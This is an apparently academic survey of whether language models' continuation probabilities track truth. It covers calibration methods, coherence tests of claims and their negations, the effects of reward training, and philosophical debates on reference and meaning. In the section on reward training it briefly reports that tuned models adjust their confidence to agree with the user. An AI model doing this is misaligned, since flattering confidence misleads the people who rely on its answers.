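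4. Convert the result with a formula fitted to other cases for which the right probabilities are known. In Dixon's illustration, the final values are 0.51, 0.48 and 0.01.

The last step can change the numbers a lot, because Dixon treats the words as uncalibrated measurements. The third step can magnify errors, a risk that also applies to "yes" and "no". If grouping and calculation introduce a total error of 0.03, and the listed states cover at least 80% of the probability, the error after division is at most 0.075. If the states may cover as little as 20%, the error can reach 0.30. The ratio of "yes" to "no" is therefore unreliable when a model rarely gives either answer.

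Dixon tested the method on two small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, using 520 artificial scenarios whose correct probabilities could be calculated exactly. On 100 scenarios held back for testing, the average Jensen–Shannon error, which is zero for a perfect match, was about 0.04 for both models. The last step raised the correlation between the entropy of the model's words and the real uncertainty about the state from −0.001 to 0.74. In a separate test on 200 market commentaries, the phrase probabilities led to the right one of four states 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for probabilities that the same model printed as numbers.

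Wording still affected the estimates. After a paraphrase, they stayed within a small preset margin in 93.8% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. When Dixon moved the evidence in front of the definitions of the states, these figures fell to 70.8% and 81.3%. This part of the study used only 24 scenarios, but changing the order adds no information, so a probability that depended only on the evidence would not have changed.

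The method needs a short list of possible states and a supply of cases with known answers. Where both exist, it shows that continuation probabilities can carry a good deal of information about the world. It can't determine truth from a model alone, because the fourth step requires someone to already know the truth about similar cases.

### Do a claim and its negation add up to one?

Credence as Hofweber and colleagues define it doesn't have to obey the laws of probability, because "Is it the case that *p*?" and "Is it the case that not *p*?" are different prompts, and a model could answer "yes" to both. They consider this a failure of rationality in the model, not a flaw in their definition. Their reason comes from the philosopher James Joyce, who proved that credences that break the laws of probability are needlessly inaccurate.

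Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. We can measure the inaccuracy of these credences by squaring the distance of each from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and adding the squares. The inaccuracy is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 if the claim is true and 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 if it is false. Lowering both credences by 0.15, to 0.55 and 0.45, makes them add up to 1 and reduces the inaccuracy in both cases, to about 0.41 and 0.61. Joyce showed that such an improvement is always available for incoherent credences and never for coherent ones.

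Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested whether the probabilities that models give to a claim and its negation add up to 1. They took 160 texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. For example, a sentence may follow from a passage, contradict it or do neither. For each label they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", which gave 480 pairs of questions. They tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, and Jev, a commercial model whose developer trained it to return calibrated probabilities instead of text. For Qwen they used both the normalised probabilities of "yes" and "no" and probabilities that the model wrote out as numbers.

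| Measurement | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, probabilities of "yes" and "no" | 0.293 | 0.74 | 196 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Qwen, printed figures | 0.122 | 1.05 | 10 pairs | 47 pairs |
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 1 pair | 31 pairs |

The Yes-No approximation, in the first row, did worst. Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in two pairs out of five. For the label "entailment", it gave an average probability of 0.11 to the statement that the label applies and 0.42 to the statement that it doesn't, which sum to 0.53 instead of 1. "Yes" and "no" together typically had about 97% of the probability before normalising, so missing answers don't explain the gap. The sums were even further from 1 when Li and colleagues replaced "not X" with "either Y or Z", so the word "not" isn't the only cause.

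The two measurements of Qwen also err in opposite directions, so if both measure the same underlying credence, at least one of them distorts it.

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, by Imel and Qi (2026), found a similar problem in simulations where agents run on small open models influence one another's opinions. Each agent prints the probability that a claim is true after seeing its neighbours' figures. For one model, Qwen3-4B, the figures for a claim and its opposite added up to 1.18 on average over 2,304 situations. In a controlled test with three models, Imel and Qi avoided negation by describing both outcomes positively, as in "the token is red" and "the token is blue" where no other colour was possible. Switching to the opposite claim still caused inconsistencies two to ten times as large as those caused by paraphrasing.

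Averaging can make the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1. If a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation, the second figure implies 0.5 for the claim, and the average is 0.6. But Imel and Qi point out that coherence does not guarantee accuracy, since a model that always answers 0.5 is perfectly coherent. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) discusses a measure that is even easier to satisfy, which counts only the amount by which the two probabilities sum to more than 1. A model that gives a low probability to both a claim and its negation gets a perfect score, so Qwen's 0.11 and 0.42 would not count as a violation.

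The best models do much better, at least with printed figures. In *Latent Coherence* (October 2026), Potash tested seven recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Simple sums came out close to 1 for all of them, with a typical error of at most 0.02. Potash therefore set a harder test, based on the rule that a claim's probability equals the average of its probabilities under each possible explanation, weighted by how likely each explanation is.

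One item asks whether a textile plant will close, given conflicting reports from sources with different track records. From the evidence, a newspaper has a 0.258 chance of being a careful source. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless, so the overall chance must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked the model for each of these figures in a separate conversation, then compared its direct answer for the overall chance with the one calculated from its other answers. The two differed on average by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Measured in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p), the gap was about three to five times as large for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model.

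Part of this gap was noise from wording. Potash asked some questions in three ways, such as "How likely is it that …?" and "Estimate the probability that …". For some models, including GLM 5.3, the gap mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of it. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, a large part of the gap appeared with every wording, so asking again wouldn't remove that part. More reasoning before the answer made no detectable difference.

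In every model, items with larger gaps tended to have less accurate answers, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Coherence is therefore useful in practice, because one can check it without knowing the truth. If two figures disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, but agreement doesn't show that either is right.

These results don't show whether the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are equally coherent in the strongest models. Potash measured the figures that the models printed, and for Qwen the two measurements gave very different results.

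### Why a model trained on text can be calibrated

When a calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are correct. Pretraining does not directly optimize for calibration, but Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models are often well calibrated when one groups their answers by meaning.

One explanation for this calibration is that pretraining tends to find any improvement that is easy to learn. Suppose that on many questions a model gives 70% of its probability to one meaning, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model would predict the correct answers better if it moved some probability away from the most probable meaning in all such cases, so pretraining should remove the gap if this change is easy to learn. The change is easy to learn only if the network can estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely its answer is to have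 a particular meaning, such as "Paris". Part of this argument is proved and part is conjecture, but its predictions can be tested. Calibration should hold for short answers and full sentences from pretrained models. It may fail when a model reasons step by step, because the result of the reasoning is hard to predict in advance, and when a model has been trained further with a different objective.

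Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions on four sets of questions, using models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. As they had predicted, only two of the six combinations of training and answering style were reliably calibrated: pretrained models answering in single words and pretrained models answering in sentences.

This supports the proxy, but the argument shows only that a model's confidence will match how often its answer agrees with the answers in its data. On trivia questions with reliable answer keys, agreeing with those answers is nearly the same as being true.

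### What training with rewards does to the probabilities

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains why the rewards used in post-training can ruin calibration. Take a type of question to which the answer is "yes" 70% of the time, and suppose the model can't tell the cases apart. Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer, and the average penalty is lowest when "yes" has a probability of exactly 0.7. Now suppose that training instead gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer. A model that says "yes" with probability q earns

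0.7 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

on average. This is highest at q = 1. The model should always say "yes", and its probability no longer reveals that it will be wrong three times in ten.

According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction tuning and training on human ratings make calibration worse even when they improve accuracy. The paper adds that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when it comes from the user, and that they may adjust their confidence to agree with the user. Most benchmarks add to the problem by giving "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a guess with even a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

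Tuning can also make a model's answers more sensitive to wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the pretrained version of Llama 2 was well calibrated on individual paraphrases of a question, while the chat version's answers varied more from one paraphrase to another.

Models that reason before they answer pose a further problem. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) examined the probability of the final decision word across many sampled answers and found that it varied too little for training to use. Rewarding correct decisions can't favour well-calibrated answers if the model almost never gives one with moderate confidence. Moderate confidence is probably rare because the reasoning has already stated a conclusion, which the last word only repeats. The probability of "yes" then measures how reliably the model repeats its conclusion,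 while any doubt about the claim lies in whether another run would reach the same conclusion. One can estimate that doubt by running the model many times and counting the answers, but in the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues the resulting shares were not reliably calibrated either.

The reward causes much of this, and developers can change it. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the model's own confidence to decide which answers to reward, and reports better calibration on mathematical and multiple-choice questions with no loss of accuracy. Jev's developer also used reinforcement learning, aiming for calibrated decisions.

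Hofweber and colleagues argue that coherence requirements apply to models tuned for truthfulness, and not to models that merely imitate an inconsistent body of text. But this tuning, as usually done, often pushes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" towards 0 or 1. The ratio that is supposed to measure the strength of a belief may therefore be least informative in the models they think these requirements apply to.

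### When the likely answer is false

Many people wrongly believe, and have written, that eating carrots greatly improves night vision. Suppose that a pretrained model, asked whether it does, assigns probability 0.50 to "yes" and 0.20 to "no". Its credence is then 0.71, and none of the methods in this section would reveal the mistake. Grouping the different wordings of each answer doesn't help, and the semantic entropy is moderate at most. If the model's credence in the negation is 0.29, its credences are also coherent.

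The TruthfulQA benchmark consists of 817 questions of this kind about health, law, finance, politics and other subjects. *HalluLens* (2025) describes one way of scoring it, which counts a model as right if the true answer has the highest log probability among the options. When the benchmark first appeared, larger models tended to be less truthful. This fits the pattern from the previous section, where larger models reproduced people's habit of writing "dog" instead of "mammal" more accurately. Those models are several years old and had little or no training in answering truthfully, so the finding doesn't show how often current chatbots repeat misconceptions. Human ratings can correct such errors, but a rater who shares a misconception will reward the wrong answer. Hofweber and colleagues mention the concern that ratings connect a model only to what the raters believe to be true.

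A well-calibrated model can still assign high probability to misconceptions. Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to each of its answers to 1,000 questions, and 800 of them are right. It is perfectly calibrated on those questions, but on a benchmark built from the 200 it got wrong, it would be 80% confident in every answer and always wrong. TruthfulQA selects for such cases less strictly, by using questions that people often get wrong. A calibrated probability of 80% is therefore a good guide to how much to trust a model on a typical question from the set used to measure its calibration. It is a much less reliable guide on a question chosen because the popular answer may be a myth.

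Measuring truthfulness on such questions is also difficult because the correct response to a myth is often a denial, so a model with a general preference for "no" could do well without any information about the subject of the myth. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove such clues by having a language model write new false answers that contain a denial but still assert the myth. Its instructions warn against writing a denial that is true, such as "No, the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon" when the task is to give a false answer about whether the Great Wall is visible from there.

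## Whether words learned from text alone can refer to things

A calibration test counts the answer "Paris" as correct because Paris is the capital of France. This assumes that "Paris" in a model's output refers to, or stands for, the city. Philosophers disagree about whether a system's words can refer to things if it has only processed text.

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, use the sentence "Peano taught in Bologna" to explain why it matters whether a model's words refer. The sentence is false, because the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano taught in Turin. Someone who doesn't know where he taught has to pick out the possible worlds in which he taught in Bologna to give the sentence a probability of truth, and they can do this only if the name refers to somebody. If "Peano" in a model's output refers to nobody, the output is neither true nor false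 of Peano, and it has no probability of truth to compare with a continuation probability.

If a language model's words do not refer to anything, the measurements in the earlier sections would still be useful. A reader can interpret the model's string as an English sentence, check it against the facts, and record how well the model's probability predicts the result, just as one can check a barometer against the weather. But only the reader's interpretation would be true or false. Baggio and Murphy think this would undermine public scrutiny of machine-written text. A language model's biography of Peano, for example, would contain no errors of its own, only strings that readers could interpret as errors.

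### The octopus and the argument from form

The best-known argument that text is not enough comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intention that somebody can use e to convey. To understand e is to work out i. Listeners do this with the help of the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same across uses. Bender and Koller leave the theory of conventional meaning open, requiring only that a conventional meaning have an interpretation, such as a way of testing it for truth against a model of the world, so truth conditions would qualify.

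In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't observe the islands, but is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. This works for small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" stand for, so O replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A may well accept this. Later, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. O has no useful answer. Bender and Koller conclude that A made sense of O's messages, which never made sense by themselves.

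The argument rests on the first three premises below. Getting from there to a conclusion about reference takes the fourth.

1. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only form.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data about only one side of it.
4. A system's words refer to something only if the system has learned what they refer to.

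The third premise is less obvious than it looks, because one side of a relation can carry information about the other. What people write depends on what they believe, and Merrill and colleagues used this to prove that ideal text probabilities determine entailments for some kinds of speaker. But entailment is a relation between sentences, so O could discover that "I have two coconuts" entails "I have a coconut" without learning what a coconut is.

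Bender and Koller themselves limit the second premise. They imagine a model that is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub and then asked for a program's output, a test they consider absurdly unfair. But they concede that such code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with outputs, and that a learner able to recognise these would have partial *grounding*, a connection between symbols and what they are about. They also exempt systems that learn from labelled entailments. Today's chatbots are further trained on people's ratings, and many accept images, so the argument applies directly only to models trained only to predict text.

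Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give usable advice in such situations because people have written a great deal about bears. Whether O can help A depends largely on how much O has read, so it is a poor test of whether O's words refer to things.

### The ants and the text message

Externalists about reference reject the fourth premise. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares two identical patterns. Ants at a picnic happen to form a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. The trail means nothing, although one can read a meaning into it. Luke has said something false about Peano, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

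Luke's knowledge of Peano doesn't explain the difference. Suppose he has read only one sentence about Peano, which wrongly credited Peano with Gödel's proof. Then the only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. His word still refers to Peano, because if it referred to Gödel, his message would be true. Following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, Mandelkern and Linzen explain why the word refers to Peano by its history. People who knew Peano used his name, others picked it up from them, and the chain reached Luke. Experts can also help fix what a word refers to. Somebody who can't tell elms from beeches still refers to elms with "elm", by deferring to people who can.

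A language model's training text consists of words with such histories. If a model trained on the sentence that Luke read, its lack of experience with Peano would matter no more than Luke's. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, reference depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of "Peano" goes back to him. They take the model's ordinary-looking conversation as some evidence that it does, but leave the question open. One reason for doubt is that membership may require at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that externalism does not remove the need for intentions.

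In one thought experiment, a man named Izzy has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through a text screen. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", and most people would agree that his words refer. This is good evidence that reference doesn't require perceiving the things one talks about. It is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is human and we naturally assume that he means something by his messages.

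In Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, another planet looks exactly like Earth, but the liquid in its lakes is XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anybody knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have written exactly the same texts. Two models, one for each planet's texts, would then give the same probability to every continuation. Yet externalists hold that "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, so "There is water in the glass" has different truth conditions on the two planets. If they are right, continuation probabilities alone can't fully determine truth conditions. This doesn't contradict the proofs about entailment, because the sentences could entail one another in the same way on both planets.

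### Words without a bearer

Baggio and Murphy accept that the externalist account applies to some words, but object that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only names and kind terms such as "Peano" and "water". The word "democracy" also has a history, but that history doesn't lead back to an object. "Here" and "us" depend on who is speaking and where. A language model isn't anywhere in particular, so "It is raining here" may have no truth conditions when a model produces it, even though the string has a continuation probability. This objection seems right about "here". It limits the externalist account without refuting it, and most factual claims that people want to check in a model's output are about named people, places and substances.

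Baggio and Murphy's objection about tokens is weaker. GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and they doubt that such fragments have the kind of history the theory requires. But the letters Luke types don't refer to anything individually either, and the name they spell can have a history even if the letters have none.

They also consider a fluent model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spelled out English sentences. They think it fairly obvious that the model's words would refer to nothing, and externalists can agree. Such a model could have the same probabilities as one trained on Wikipedia, so the case resembles Twin Earth, except that one model's words don't refer at all.

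Baggio and Murphy disagree most deeply with Mandelkern and Linzen about what refers. They follow P. F. Strawson, who argued in the 1950s that people, not words, refer to things. On their view, Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same data, and the reader supplies a referent in both cases but suspects an intention only behind Luke's message. A model's output is then true or false only relative to someone's understanding of it. They suggest that the characters a model plays, rather than the model itself, might count as members of a linguistic community, so that one can take "electron" in a machine-written summary as "referring to" electrons. Since they put "referring to" in quotation marks, it is unclear how much this differs from a reader's interpretation.

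### Inheriting a name without intending to

Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* works out how a language model could join the chain of speakers that, in Kripke's theory, connects a name to the thing it refers to. Somebody first names the thing by pointing to it or describing it, and others then pass the name on. Whoever learns the name must intend to use it as the previous speaker did, so a person who hears of Napoleon and decides to call a pet aardvark "Napoleon" is not referring to the emperor.

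Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, but argues that they don't need any to inherit a name. The intention only has to secure continuity between earlier and later uses. Once people have learned a name, they mostly use it automatically, and it keeps its referent unless they decide to use it differently. For a model, training secures the continuity, since developers build models to use words as they are used in the training texts, and a model without intentions can't decide to use a name differently. Koch concludes that the names in a model's output refer, but leaves open whether the model itself refers to anything.

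Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls this strategy needlessly controversial. Models process words as vectors and can't see that a beach ball is red, so Green doubts that they use words in "just the same way" as people. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that continuity of use doesn't require the same mechanism or the same abilities. This seems correct, because the causal theory never required speakers to recognise what they name. Green proposes instead that words keep their ordinary meaning if they are produced in a way that is sensitive to grammar. Somebody who doesn't know Swahili can utter "Mbwa anabweka" in this way, and "mbwa" still refers to dogs. Koch objects that the speaker must at least intend to utter Swahili, since a cough that happens to sound like "go" isn't a word.

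Invented names are a harder case for Koch's account than Green's examples. Suppose a model supports a claim by citing a historian who doesn't exist. The first name and surname occur in the training text, but no causal chain leads from the whole name to a person, so on the causal theory it refers to nobody. The citation can still be as probable a continuation as a real one. So the continuation probability alone doesn't show whether the sentence has a probability of truth at all.

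Names with several bearers raise a related problem. A person usually hears "Paris" in a conversation about one city, but a model trains on texts about Paris in France and Paris in Texas together. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that a name's history of use does not explain how a model selects the right bearer in context. Rhee looks for the answer in stable numerical relations among the model's internal states, formed in training from the ways people use the name. He regards the resulting reference as derivative because it depends on people's dealings with the world.

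### Reference by design

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees with Koch that a chatbot's sentences can be true or false, but denies that its names belong to human chains of communication. Training uses internet posts only as data about which words follow which. Similarly, someone who counts how often "and" occurs in philosophy books uses the books as data, and what Kant meant doesn't affect the count.

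Wheeler derives reference from the intentions of the designers. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" has no intentions, but the display can be true because people designed it to show the temperature. Wheeler also imagines a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an e-mail account and get automatic messages from their bank. Each "Samuel" in these messages refers to one of them, even though nobody at the bank has either man in mind. Wheeler argues that ChatGPT's answers are likewise true or false because developers succeeded in designing it to give true answers. On this view, a duplicate of ChatGPT that came into existence by accident would not be stating truths, because its output would have no human origin.

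Wheeler partly relies on ChatGPT's description of how it works, which is weak evidence against Koch. The comparison with counting the word "and" is also imperfect, because predicting the next word after "Peano taught in" requires information about Peano, and counting does not.

If design determines what an output is for, it also affects what a probability is for. Developers design a pretrained model's continuation probabilities to predict text. The developer of Jev, the commercial model in the tests of claims and their negations, instead trained it to return calibrated probabilities. Jev's figures represent probabilities of truth by design, just as a thermostat's display represents temperature, and both can be inaccurate.

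*The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), also gives function a central place, but locates it in the model's internal states. As Rhee summarises their account, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing through a causal connection, and if a selection process has given it the function of doing so. Text can provide the connection indirectly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on human feedback puts certain models in the right relation to the world, and that having senses or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. They distinguish this *referential* grounding from other things called grounding: links to perception, other words, a conversation partner's understanding and stored knowledge. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models could be just as successful without referential grounding.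 Twin Earth suggests that they could, at least as predictors of text.

### Meaning from inference

Other philosophers deny that meaning must start from reference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the view of Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody perceives justice or a prime number, but one can learn from text how these concepts relate to others. The philosopher Robert Brandom developed *inferentialism*, which bases the meaning of a whole language on such relations. On this view, to know what "Fido is a dog" means is to know what one may infer from it, what would justify it and what it rules out.

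Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply Brandom's inferentialism to language models and reject truth-conditional semantics for them. They argue that what counts as truth for a model is relative to its training data, so truth-conditional semantics would make its output meaningless, a result they find counterintuitive. But this assumes that the output is meaningful, which Bender and Koller deny. Externalists would also reject the inference from how a model learned a sentence to what the sentence means.

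Inferential links between sentences yield something with the structure of truth conditions. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat". Of the four ways of accepting or rejecting these sentences, the entailment rules out accepting the first and rejecting the second. The remaining three correspond to John having no cats, exactly one cat, or two or more. Doing the same for every sentence of a language produces a complete set of consistent descriptions, which can serve as possible worlds. Each sentence's proposition is then the set of descriptions that include it, and one could assign probabilities to these sets.

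However, the construction doesn't determine who John is or which description is correct. Swapping "John" and "Mary" everywhere in the language would leave the pattern of links unchanged. Inferentialists can answer that a word's role also includes how people apply it to things in front of them and act on it, but a text only describes this use.

Arai and Tsugawa fill the gap with a consensus theory of truth, which they base on a model's interaction with people and on training with human ratings. In a footnote they accept that if agreement defines truth, one could say that a model's outputs have truth conditions after all. So although inferentialism replaces truth conditions when truth means agreement with the world, it can yield them when truth means agreement among people. A continuation probability would probably be a better estimate of truth in the sense of agreement among people, but then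 a widespread myth, such as that carrots improve night vision, might count as true.

Even on an inferentialist theory, a continuation probability does not itself measure meaning. The inferences that matter in Brandom's theory are those that speakers are entitled to draw, whereas a pretrained model estimates what speakers write. In tests by Richardson and colleagues, the probability of "mammal" relative to "dog" fell as the models grew, although everyone is entitled to infer that a dog is a mammal.

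### Five positions and a sixth

According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the language researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the published views into five positions and adds a sixth. He assigns Bender and Koller to "syntax only", Piantadosi and Hill and Baggio and Murphy to "inference only", and his own earlier work to "world models". Mandelkern and Linzen and Koch belong under "chains of use", and Coelho Mollo and Millière under "chatbots only". Arai and Tsugawa come closest to "inference only", though they don't think anything is missing. Wheeler's view resembles "chatbots only", but with the designers' intentions in place of feedback. The last column of the table shows what a continuation probability would be on each position.

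| Position | Do a model's words refer? | What a continuation probability would be |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No, and they have no other meaning | An estimate of how text continues, which only a reader can connect with truth |
| Inference only | No, but they have inferential meaning | At most a sign of which sentences follow from which |
| World models | Yes, because internal states mirror the structure of the world | Possible evidence about the world, if the model computes it from those states |
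| Chains of use | Yes, because of the words' history | A number for a sentence with truth conditions, which the number does not help to determine |
| Chatbots only | Only after training on human feedback | A number for a string without a truth value before that training, and for a true or false sentence afterwards |
| Both causes (Søgaard's own) | Yes, because of history and internal states | Possible evidence about the world, for a sentence whose names get their bearers from history |

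If only chatbots' words refer to things, the probabilities would match the facts best in models whose words refer to nothing, because Nakkiran and colleagues found that the most reliably calibrated models were those that had only been pretrained. Søgaard objects on different grounds. Suppose a pretrained model already converses so well that training on feedback changes none of its parameters. The model is then identical before and after the training, yet its words refer only afterward, and the same difference would hold between copies made before and copies made after. He calls this absurd. But a genuine coin and a perfect forgery also differ only in their history, and externalists already accept that identical speakers on Earth and Twin Earth refer to different things.

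Søgaard argues against the "inference only" view by noting that researchers can align the word vectors of two languages without any translations and read off which words correspond. He infers that the vectors contain more than relations within one language. Bender and Koller had already considered unsupervised translation, and thought that if it became accurate, this might only show that translation doesn't require understanding. Aligning English with French also doesn't connect either vocabulary to things. Alignment with representations of images is better evidence of reference, because cameras produced the images. Søgaard calls the result *weak* referential semantics, a relation to some representation of the world rather than to the world itself.

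Søgaard finds "chains of use" too permissive, since a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would also have the right causal history. This is a serious objection to history as an account of understanding, but a weaker one to history as an account of reference, because Luke can refer to Peano while understanding hardly anything about him. In Søgaard's own view, internal states fix the reference of words such as colour terms, and history fixes the reference of names. This seems the most plausible of the six positions, given how differently "red" and "Peano" work, but he admits that the reasons for choosing between history and internal states are not strong.

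### The same sentence with and without support

In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that a model's words refer, and asks what follows about its accuracy. His example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory may produce it with a calibrated instrument, whose logs and later checks can reveal a mistake, while a language model may produce it because such numbers are common in reports of this kind. The truth conditions are the same in both cases, but only the laboratory's sentence depends on how much lead is in the sample.

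Reynolds accepts that text can pass on the effects of past corrections, so a model can be right about much that people have already checked. But when it works from its training alone, new facts can't change its answer. Search, running code and measuring instruments can each bring in new facts, and he predicts that each will help mainly with tasks that need the kind of information it provides. For example, a model that writes "3.2" for a sample is reporting a measurement if the instrument's log is in its context. Without the log, it might give "3.2" just as high a probability after a prompt full of similar reports, whatever the sample contains.

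## Whether a sentence needs a speaker's intention to have meaning

A history of past uses connects "Peano" to one mathematician, but "bat" has two such histories, one for flying animals and one for sports equipment. An output containing "bat" can't be simply true or false until something settles which history applies. When a person speaks, their intention seems to settle this. Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models have no suitable intentions, so everything they write is meaningless. If they are right, a continuation probability is always the probability of a string with no truth conditions of its own.

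### Grice's account of meaning

The idea that meaning comes from intentions goes back to a 1957 paper by Paul Grice. On his account, a speaker who means something intends to affect the audience's state of mind by getting them to recognise this intention. Suppose you leave a wet umbrella in the hall so that your flatmate will realise it is raining. Your plan works even if she thinks you left it there by accident. If you say "It's raining" instead, she learns about the rain by recognising what you want to tell her.

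This is a theory of what a *speaker* means, but Grice hoped to explain the meaning of words and sentences in the same way. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) describes how later philosophers gave intentions a larger role. Its example is the sentence "He noticed a weird racket in the closet". English has two words spelled "racket", one for a noise and one for sports equipment, and according to David Kaplan the speaker's intention determines which one they have used. Kaplan also thought that intentions determine what "that" and "there" refer to. On this view, we can't say which words someone has produced unless they had the right intentions.

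### The argument from ambiguity

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue as follows:

1. An output has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has certain intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models do not have these attitudes.
3. Therefore, the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

The next section discusses whether the second premise is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first with examples about a woman named Sita. She sees a bat, the piece of sports equipment, stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they naturally think she is talking about the sports equipment, and on that interpretation her sentence is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" means here, even though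 no listener could reasonably have guessed it.

The second example is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them, which makes four readings. The most natural is that Maya was wearing her own. But if we know that Sita needs her red glasses to see distant things, we can easily read the second sentence as being about Sita.

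Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, and the average height for boys his age is 102 to 109 cm. When Sita says "Malik is quite tall", the sentence is true if she is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that if a model wrote one of these sentences, there would be no fact about what it had said, so its output would be meaningless. But a sentence can lack a single meaning without being meaningless. If neither woman was wearing glasses, the sentence about the glasses is false on all four readings. If nothing is stuck in the window, "A bat is stuck in the window" is false on either meaning of "bat". Unlike a meaningless string, an ambiguous sentence excludes some possible worlds even if nobody has disambiguated it.

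They also make an exception for "tall" when the output relies on an earlier prompt. This exception is broad because a chatbot nearly always writes in response to somebody. For example, a user who asks whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old has already chosen the comparison.

### From ambiguous sentences to all of language

These examples concern sentences with several readings, but the conclusion is about all outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument in four steps:

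1. Words in themselves are only sounds or marks, which people could interpret in infinitely many ways.
2. A community's conventions give words their standing meanings, and these conventions are arbitrary.
3. People can communicate only if they converge on the same interpretation.
4. The speaker's intention determines which conventions apply on a particular occasion.

They illustrate the last step with "There is something in the boot." In Canada a boot is footwear, but in Britain it can also be the luggage space of a car, so Sita's intention determines which English she is speaking. But her intention isn't always enough. Among Canadians in Toronto, she can't use "boot" to mean part of a car, because she has no reason to expect them to understand.

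Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that speakers can have these attitudes implicitly. This is their reply to the objection that requiring the attitudes demands too much of ordinary speakers, since a child can talk without having the concept of a convention. Sita, for example, has two concepts, one for each kind of bat. For her to intend the animal, it is enough that a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say "bat".

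The fourth step is the weakest. The boot example shows that an intention can determine which of two conventions applies when people actually follow both. "Spain" refers to the same country in Canada and Britain, so no intention is needed to settle which country it refers to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also count languages that nobody speaks, in which "Spain" could mean anything. Something must exclude those languages, but the word's history can do this. A model writes "Spain" because speakers of English wrote it, while the ants that accidentally traced a sentence in the sand had no such connection to English. The argument shows that something must connect an output to a convention, but not that only the producer's attitudes can do so.

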